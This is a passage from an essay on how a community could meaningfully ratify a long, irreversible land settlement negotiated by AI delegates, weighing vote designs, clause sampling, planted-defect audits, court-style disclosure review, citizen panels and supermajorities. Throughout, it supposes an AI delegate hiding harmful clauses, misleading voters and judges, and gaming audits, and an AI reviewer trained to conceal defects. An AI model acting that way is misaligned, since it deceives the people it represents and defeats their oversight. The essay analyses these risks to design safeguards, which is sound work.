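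There is good evidence that voting can create acceptance without changing much else. For *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose local development projects either by direct vote or through meetings of representatives. The two methods led to broadly similar projects, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied and more willing to contribute. Their satisfaction may have been reasonable, however, because villagers can judge whether they need a road or a well.

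The premise about other safeguards decides the matter. Suppose a settlement is bad and a vote would block it with probability b. Without a vote, someone would stop or repair it by other means with probability c₀. After a yes vote, that probability falls to c₁, because people think the question is closed. The vote makes it more likely that the bad settlement survives if

(1 − b)(1 − c₁) > 1 − c₀

Suppose other safeguards catch 30 percent of bad settlements without a vote (c₀) and 10 percent of those that reach them with one (c₁). The vote then has to block more than about 22 percent of bad settlements to reduce the number that survive. A vote that blocks none does harm if it weakens the other safeguards at all. A vote that leaves those safeguards unchanged cannot make a bad settlement more likely to survive. The calculation leaves out good settlements that voters reject by mistake.

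The charge that a vote without understanding is worse than no vote is much weaker when the settlement is irreversible. Nobody can repair the deal afterwards, with or without a vote, so the vote cannot discourage later repairs. It can still displace efforts to fix the deal beforehand. If the Preservers' leaders would have paid for an independent groundwater study but cancel it because "the people will decide", the vote is worse than none. If the study goes ahead anyway, the vote adds at least some chance that the deal will be rejected.

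Green would still have the public review and approve an agency's use of an algorithm. He proposes that the agency should first have to justify the algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight of it will work. He objects to approval that replaces this evidence.

### What an uninformed vote can still do

Defenders of ratification can accept that most voters will not understand the text and still reject the charge. People often consent to a procedure without knowing its result. Two firms that agree to arbitration do not know what the arbitrator will decide, and the loser cannot complain that it never approved the award. The Preservers might likewise have agreed on how to choose, instruct and supervise their delegate, and the final vote would confirm that the delegate followed those rules.

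Agency law gives this reply some support. DeMott notes that a principal can authorise an agent in advance in very general terms, but must know what she is approving if she ratifies the agent's act afterwards. Under the American Law Institute's rule, however, a principal can excuse disloyalty only in a specific act, or in a specified type of act that she could reasonably expect. Consent to a procedure therefore works best when the delegate is loyal, which uninformed voters cannot easily check.

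The philosopher John Rawls distinguished two kinds of fair procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). When people gamble fairly, any result is fair, because no separate standard exists for who should have won. But a fair criminal trial can still convict an innocent person. The settlement has elements of both. The Preservers might accept any fair way of dividing two equally good valleys, but a fair procedure would not make it true that clause 305 leaves the wetlands intact.

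A vote can also express authority. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, argues that knowing best does not give someone the right to rule, because others can reasonably dispute who the experts are. On this view, the ballot shows that the Preservers have the right to decide the future of the north, whatever their delegate knows. They have that right even if they do not understand hydrology, just as a patient can refuse surgery without a medical degree.

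This reply can explain why the settlement needs the Preservers' approval, but it does not show that the settlement serves them well. Someone with the right to make a decision can still make a terrible one, and is more likely to if her advisers have concealed the facts. The reply also assumes that the Preservers could realistically have refused.

The prospect of a vote also disciplines delegates, but only over terms that voters will notice. The *Corwin* rule suggests how a vote could discipline them over other terms too, since directors who want a vote to protect a merger have a reason to disclose the material facts beforehand. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* compares the rule with agency law, where full disclosure followed by knowing, uncoerced assent "cleanses" an agent's disloyal act. If a yes vote protected the Preservers' delegate and its developer regardless of what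 they had revealed, they would lose this incentive to disclose.

### Dissenters and people not yet born

Suppose 51 percent of the Preservers approve the settlement, and one of the other 49 percent has read clause 871 and voted no. She did not consent to the settlement. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) compares people in her position to a defendant whose jurors ignored the evidence. He argues that people have a right not to have high-stakes decisions imposed on them by others who decide incompetently. If most yes voters never opened the text, she can object to how they voted as well as to the result.

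The majority can answer the dissenter with Estlund's argument that knowing better does not entitle her to decide for everyone. She could accept this and still claim that the others owed her some consideration. A majority that ignored her warning about clause 871 has a weaker claim on her acceptance than one that examined the warning and disagreed, though the settlement could bind her equally in both cases.

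Shareholders are in a better position than she is. In *Corwin*, the lower court emphasised that when investors bought their shares, they already knew how the company's management contract limited its options. An investor who dislikes a company can usually sell. Most Preservers were born into their community and cannot sell their share of the northern forests.

People born after the vote have even less say. Under American law, DeMott explains, a principal must have existed when her agent acted, but if she was too young then, she can ratify the deal as an adult. English and Scots law also require her to have had legal capacity when the agent acted. A Preserver child could therefore ratify the settlement later under the American rule but not the English one, and a grandchild born ten years after the vote could not ratify it under either.

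In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that no generation has the right to bind the next. He used mortality tables to calculate that laws and public debts should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that the living sometimes take on debts to benefit later generations, who may then fairly owe part of the cost. He also thought that people who live under existing laws without overturning them give a kind of tacit assent.

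People tacitly assent to a law only if they could have changed it, and the Preservers' grandchildren could not change an irreversible settlement. Madison's point about benefits is more useful. The grandchildren might fairly have to respect the Expanders' valleys in return for the forests and undammed rivers their grandparents secured. But if the Preservers gained nothing of lasting value in return for clause 305, the same argument would give the grandchildren no reason to accept the loss of the wetlands.

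## Designing a vote that reviews the deal

The Preservers cannot give their grandchildren a vote, but they can decide what goes on their own ballot and who examines the text beforehand. They could ask for a deal that is easier to judge, bring in reviewers, or make the settlement harder to approve. Each option has drawbacks, and a capable delegate working to get a bad settlement approved could try to defeat any of them.

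### Simpler deals

The most direct way to narrow the comprehension gap is to agree on less. Suppose the Preservers can choose a settlement that they fully understand and that is worth 60 to them. They can also choose a complex one that is worth 100 if it is sound but costs them 500 if it contains a disastrous flaw. If p is the chance of such a flaw, the complex deal is better on average only when

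100(1 − p) − 500p > 60

so p has to be below about 6.7 percent. The complex deal is worth 70 on average if the chance is 5 percent, and only 40 if it is 10 percent. People who have never ratified anything similar would struggle to tell those two risks apart.

A good review would justify taking more risk. Suppose reviewers catch half of the flawed deals and raise no false alarms, and the Preservers can still take the simple deal if the reviewers find a flaw. Then the complex deal is better when p is below 12.5 percent.

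A deal can be short and still be hard for voters to judge. "The Expanders may use groundwater sustainably" is easy to read, but voters have to guess what will later count as sustainable. A ban on pumping within fifty miles of the wetlands is also short, and its consequences are much easier to foresee. However, the ban would also stop the Expanders from using some water that they could have pumped safely.

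If the Preservers limited only the number of words, a delegate could meet the limit by using vague terms or moving the detail into later technical protocols. Requiring a simple deal also rules out some of the unusual divisions that would have served both communities best.

### Voting in parts

The Preservers could instead split the settlement and vote on each part separately, so that benefits in one part could not win votes for a harm in another. But this can destroy a trade that both communities want:

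| Part | Preservers | Expanders |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers stay undammed | +10 | −4 |
| Limited mining | −4 | +10 |
| Both together | +6 | +6 |

Each community gains 6 from the whole package. If they vote on the parts separately, the Expanders reject river protection, the Preservers reject the mining, and both end up with nothing.

Separate votes can also go wrong within one community. Suppose three Preserver districts vote on three parts. Each district gains 1 from each of two parts and loses 3 from the third, and each loses on a different part. Every part passes two to one, but every district ends up 1 worse off than if all three had failed.

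Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, prove that this is a general problem. They consider methods that decide each part separately, use the same rule for each, and treat all voters alike. With three or more parts, or an even number of voters, any such method can produce an outcome that every voter would swap for the same alternative.

Majority voting does guarantee this when an odd number of voters decide two parts. The two majorities then share at least one voter, who gets exactly the combination she wanted and would lose from any change. The proof does not show how often bad outcomes occur in other cases. Bad outcomes cannot occur under majority rule if every voter judges an outcome only by how many parts go her way.

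Voters face another difficulty when their opinion of one part of a deal depends on what happens to another. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, gives the example of a voter who wants longer prison sentences only if the state also builds more prisons. If she has to vote on both proposals at once, she cannot know whether to support longer sentences. *The Paradox of Multiple Elections*, also by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, shows that the winning combination can even be the one that the fewest voters chose.

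They suggest holding the votes one after another, or letting people vote on combinations. A ballot could list the four combinations of two linked proposals, or the eight of three, but twenty proposals produce more than a million. Voting in sequence would not save the trade between the communities either. Once the rivers were protected, the Preservers would have no reason to approve the mines, and the Expanders would foresee this and refuse to protect the rivers. The communities could agree that neither part takes effect unless both pass, but that would restore the package vote.

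Separate votes are safer when each part is already a good trade for both sides. If the settlement were twenty regional deals, each would have about 7,500 words, and voters could reject one without losing the others. They would have less text to understand at a time, and a delegate would find it harder to hide a clause among unrelated benefits. But the communities would lose any gains from trading one region for another. A delegate could also put clause 730, on survey models, in a section of general rules that every regional deal relied on. Voters could then reject the clause only by rejecting everything.

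### Reading a random sample

If nobody has time to study the whole settlement, reviewers can study some of its clauses in depth. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 clauses are harmful and reviewers choose 50 clauses at random. The chance that they include at least one harmful clause is

1 − C(990, 50) / C(1000, 50)

or about 40 percent. The reviewers may also read a harmful clause without recognising it:

| Harmful clauses among the 1,000 | Readers recognise every harmful clause they read | Readers recognise 30 percent |
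|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 percent | 14 percent |
| 1 | 5 percent | 1.5 percent |

Reviewers would have to read about 260 clauses to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. If an expert needs two days to study a clause properly, the review would take 520 working days, compared with 100 for the smaller sample.

Giving each clause to more readers would help only if they did not all miss the same harms.

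Oregon uses random samples to check whether a petition for a ballot measure has enough valid signatures. The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum* lets officials reject a petition for having too few only if two separate samples both show a shortfall. The second sample must be larger, and together they must cover at least 5 percent of the signatures. Reading 50 clauses out of 1,000 covers the same share, but the petition check is much more reliable because officials only need to estimate what proportion of signatures is valid. Someone reviewing a deal needs to find any single bad clause that could make the Preservers lose their wetlands.

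Sampling is also poor at finding harms that depend on several clauses. To see that the settlement allows automated mines in the north, a reader has to connect clauses 12, 640 and 871. A random sample of 50 clauses has about a 1 in 8,500 chance of including all three. Reviewers could follow each clause's definitions and cross-references, but they would then have time to review fewer clauses.

The Preservers should draw the sample only after the delegates file the final text, so that nobody can move a harmful term out of the sample. But a delegate that knows a random check is coming could still put all the harm in one clause or divide it among several that look harmless.

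### Testing voters and reviewers

A community could test whether its voters have understood a summary of the settlement by asking a random group of them whether the settlement allows automated mines north of the river. Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, used true-or-false questions of this kind in their research on American ballot measures. They scored each answer from −2 (confident and wrong) to +2 (confident and right). This scale distinguishes voters who know they are uninformed from those whom a summary has misled.

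The Preservers could postpone the vote until, say, 80 percent of the group answered the main questions correctly. If too few did, the community would have to explain the settlement better. It should not bar the people who failed from voting, as some American states once did when they used literacy tests to exclude Black citizens.

Such a survey would be cheap, but it would measure only what people know about the text. The survey's writers might never think to ask about clause 730, and a delegate that learned the questions in advance could teach voters only the answers. The settlement's critics should therefore write some of the questions after the official summary is final.

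An independent team can test the reviewers by adding, say, 20 harmful clauses to a working copy of the settlement before the review. If the reviewers find 6 of them, they seem to catch about 30 percent of such defects, although with only 20 planted clauses the true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 54 percent. If they also find 3 genuine defects, the best estimate is that the draft contained about 10, of which 7 remain.

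The team can also give reviewers clean copies to see how often they raise false alarms. Both rates help voters decide whether a warning should change their vote.

The team would have to deposit a sealed list of the planted clauses before the review. Otherwise, when a reviewer found a real trap, a delegate could claim it was one of the plants. After the review, the team would remove every planted clause and publish the list, so anyone could compare the final text with the copy the reviewers read.

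This test takes reviewers' time, and it can make them seem better at finding defects than they are. People can plant only the kinds of defects they can think of, and a more capable delegate may hide its own much better. If the delegate helped choose which defects to plant, it could pick easy ones so that voters would trust a weak review.

Separate AI reviewers could read every clause and compare all 499,500 pairs of clauses, which no group of people could do in a reasonable time. But voters who cannot judge the settlement may also be unable to judge a reviewer's report on it, so they would have to decide which AI system to trust. Warren and Gastil, in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, describe the same problem with human experts. Citizens have to trust others to judge most public questions for them, but institutions often give them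 little help in deciding whom to trust. A reviewer from another developer, with its own evidence about groundwater, would be less likely to repeat the delegate's mistakes. Testing the reviewer with planted defects could show how often it misses problems, but not whether it would report one it had been trained or bribed to hide.

### Disclosure and an outside judge

American bankruptcy law requires court review before some votes. When a company reorganises under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, its creditors vote on a plan that may pay them less than they are owed. Justia's *The Disclosure Statement in Chapter 11* describes the usual process. The plan's sponsor files a disclosure statement, the court holds a hearing on it, and nobody may ask creditors for their votes until the court has approved it. There are exceptions for some small businesses and for plans on which creditors voted before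 the bankruptcy began.

The U.S. Code's *Postpetition disclosure and solicitation* (2018) requires the statement to contain "adequate information". This means enough detail for a typical investor in the creditors' position to make an informed judgement about the plan, as far as the company's history and records allow. The judge also considers how complex the case is and how much it would cost to provide more detail.

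Judges do refuse some statements. The American Bankruptcy Institute's page on the law, *§ 1125*, lists a California case from May 2025 in which the statement lacked adequate information and the plan contained a clause that would have protected people from liability for acts after the plan took effect. In a New York case, a judge held that creditors had not consented to release outsiders from liability merely because they could have opted out. The Preservers could adopt both rules in case the settlement contained a clause protecting the companies behind the delegates.

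A procedure like the one in the bankruptcy code would delay the delegates' campaign for a yes vote until a judge had approved an honest account of clause 305. Voters would then know more about the text and the forecasts behind it. But they might learn nothing about better deals, because the code does not require the disclosure statement to give the same information about other possible plans. A delegate could also hide the groundwater risk in thousands of accurate pages.

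In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many, and a judge reviews the deal itself. Class members do not vote on a settlement. Under Rule 23(e), reproduced in NCLC's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2019), the court may approve one that would bind them only after a hearing, and only if it finds the deal "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Mondaq's *Increased Scrutiny Means Increased Costs* lists what the judge has to consider:

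- whether the class's representatives and lawyers represented it adequately
- whether the two sides bargained at arm's length
- whether the class gets enough, given the lawyers' fees, any side agreements and the way the money will reach people
- whether the deal treats class members fairly in relation to each other

The tests for arm's-length bargaining and side agreements could help expose a hidden purpose. A judge who applied them might discover who proposed clause 730 and what the other side received for it.

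These hearings are weak because both sides of the lawsuit want the judge to approve the settlement. The Center for Class Action Fairness, which campaigns against settlements it considers unfair, told the rules committee that judges would usually hear only from parties who favoured approval. In *Class Action Settlements*, the retired judges King and Gandhi (2018) add that lawyers sometimes treated the court's preliminary approval as a formality. Amendments that took effect in December 2018 made the parties supply more of their evidence at that stage. But judges still have wide discretion over how much information is enough, according to guidelines circulated by GW Law.

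The Preservers' and the Expanders' delegates would both defend the settlement they had written, so the judge would need to hear from an official opponent with access to the negotiating record, a budget for experts and a reward for finding serious defects. This would cost money and sometimes delay a good settlement.

Even then, the judge would have no easy standard to apply. If a class has a 15 percent chance of winning $100 million at trial, its claim is worth roughly $15 million before costs, so an offer of $2 million looks poor. A judge cannot do the same calculation for a forest that some Preservers consider priceless. A delegate that could mislead voters about the wetlands might also mislead the judge, who would depend on the same forecast.

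### Citizen panels

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review gives a small group of voters time to study a ballot measure on behalf of everyone else. The state legislature created it in 2009. Under the law, a commission selects 18 to 24 people who roughly match the state's voters in where they live, party membership, voting history and age. The commission pays them to meet for three to five consecutive days, normally for at least 24 hours in total. Supporters and opponents of the measure get equal time unless most panellists decide otherwise.

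The panel then writes statements of up to 250 words each on its main findings and the arguments on each side. The state prints them in the pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

A panel can find consequences that most voters would miss. In 2010, a panel in Oregon examined Measure 73, which set long minimum sentences for some repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. Twenty of the 24 panellists agreed that the measure would unintentionally subject offenders aged 15 to 17 to mandatory 25-year sentences (Citizens' Initiative Review, 2021). The panel opposed the measure by 21 votes to 3, but 57 percent of Oregon's voters approved it.

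Gastil and colleagues' 2023 study combined experiments on 13 such panels in five states. Shortly before each election, the researchers randomly chose which voters would see a panel's statement, then asked all of them true-or-false questions. Voters who had not seen the statement answered correctly 44 percent of the time, and those who had seen it about 60 percent. The study also reports an increase of about 10 percentage points, so 16 points is best treated as the upper end. It describes the effect as small in most cases. The statements improved voters' accuracy on all 13 subjects except Measure 73.

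Official voter guides helped less than the panel's statements. In the experiments that compared the two, people who read only the panel's statement answered 50 percent of the questions correctly, and people who read only the state's guide answered 44 percent correctly. But the statements may also have misled some readers. On 3 of the 69 questions with enough data, people who read them did significantly worse than other voters, although this could have been chance because the researchers tested so many questions.

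Many voters never see the panel's work. *Empowering Voters through Better Information* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015) found that 36 percent of Oregon voters read the panel's statements in 2014. If those readers gained 10 to 16 percentage points and nobody else learned anything, the electorate's average would rise by about 4 to 6 points.

The 2015 evaluation suggests that readers responded to the panel's findings and not just to its vote. In an experiment on Measure 90, which would have changed Oregon's primary elections, 56 percent of people who had not read the statement planned to vote yes, compared with 44 percent of those who had. Including the panel's 14-to-5 vote against the measure in the statement made no significant difference.

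The order of the arguments also affected how readers judged them. In a county vote on genetically modified seeds, 63 percent of readers called the opposing arguments weak when the supporting ones came first, but 61 percent called the opposing arguments strong when those came first. The order did not significantly change how people planned to vote, but a community should still set it at random rather than let either side choose.

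*Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) found similar gains across many groups of voters, though slightly smaller ones for ethnic minorities and some income groups. The study summarised in The Living Library's *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* found that people were on average unsure about the panels or somewhat distrustful of them, but that the panels' statements improved their knowledge largely regardless of trust.

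Panels are expensive enough that Oregon has had to economise. The reviews rely on private money, according to the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics. The Oregon Revised Statutes' *Determination of sufficient funds for commission and citizen panels* requires the commission to decide four months before an election whether it can afford any panels. In 2014, the organisers cut the panels from five days to four and dropped the neutral background witnesses. The 2015 evaluation reports that the shorter schedule caused some disruption, and recommends bringing the witnesses back. In earlier years, panellists given the choice had always asked for these witnesses over more time with the campaigns.

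The Preservers' settlement would be too long for one panel, whose members would spend about ten of their 24 hours just reading it. Forty panels could take 25 clauses each, but then only 2.4 percent of the possible pairs of clauses would go to the same panel. Another panel would have to look for conflicts between the forty panels' findings.

Panels mainly help voters understand the text and its likely effects. They could also tell voters about better deals, since the 2015 evaluation recommends that statements describe other ways to achieve a measure's aims if the panel has discussed any. A delegate would have to persuade only 24 people to defeat a panel, which would be easiest if it supplied all their evidence. The panellists should therefore choose some of their own witnesses, including at least one hydrologist who has never relied on the delegate's data.

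### Supermajorities, delay and a second vote

A community can also require more than a bare majority. Creditors in a bankruptcy vote in classes, and PolicyRisk's *§1126 Acceptance of Plan* explains that a class accepts a plan only if the creditors who vote for it hold at least two thirds of the money owed to those voting. The law also requires them to be more than half of the creditors voting, so that a few large lenders cannot decide the result alone.

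A higher threshold does not tell voters anything new, but it can protect them from moderate error. Suppose 101 Preservers vote independently, and at least 68 must say yes under a two-thirds rule:

| Chance that each voter says yes | Passes by simple majority | Passes by two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 2 percent | Almost never |
| 60 percent | 98 percent | 8 percent |
| 80 percent | Almost always | Almost always |

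The two-thirds rule makes a large difference if each voter has a 60 percent chance of being misled about a harmful settlement, but almost none if the chance is 80 percent. If everyone trusts the same wrong summary, the settlement could pass even a vote that required unanimity.

The same rule would block many good settlements. If each voter has a 60 percent chance of recognising a good deal, it passes only 8 percent of the time. A small group could also demand favours in exchange for the last few votes. The Preservers might accept these drawbacks for an irreversible deal, but only if they could tolerate the race that follows a rejection.

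Delay gives people time to find problems they could not find in a week. If critics have a 5 percent chance of discovering a hidden flaw each month, they have a 46 percent chance of discovering it within a year and 71 percent within two. The race for territory may start in the meantime, so the communities could first ratify a short truce, which voters could understand without much help. A delegate could get around the delay by choosing harms that nobody could detect until the settlement had been in force for decades.

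The Preservers could also require a second yes vote before the settlement becomes permanent. Suppose a harmful settlement has a 30 percent chance of passing any one vote, and a good one has a 90 percent chance. If the votes are independent, a harmful settlement passes both 9 percent of the time and a good one 81 percent of the time. But if people vote again after reading the same summary, they will probably repeat their mistake, and the chance of approving the harmful settlement stays close to 30 percent. To avoid this, the community would need new evidence or different reviewers before the second vote.

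Repeated votes can also work in the delegates' favour. If they can resubmit a rejected settlement until it passes, a harmful one with a 30 percent chance of passing each time has a 66 percent chance of passing within three votes. Oregon's petition rule requires two samples before officials can reject a petition, to protect the petitioners. The Preservers would need the opposite rule to protect themselves from an irreversible mistake, with two votes required to approve the settlement and only one to reject it.

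A trial period would make the second vote better informed. The first vote could let the Expanders pump at a tenth of the rate in clause 305 for ten years while independent hydrologists measured the wetlands. During the trial, no one could clear a forest or build a mine. The Preservers would then have some results to judge, although the Expanders would have to wait for most of their gains. A delegate could still choose a full pumping rate that would drain the wetlands, even though a tenth of that rate did little damage during the trial.
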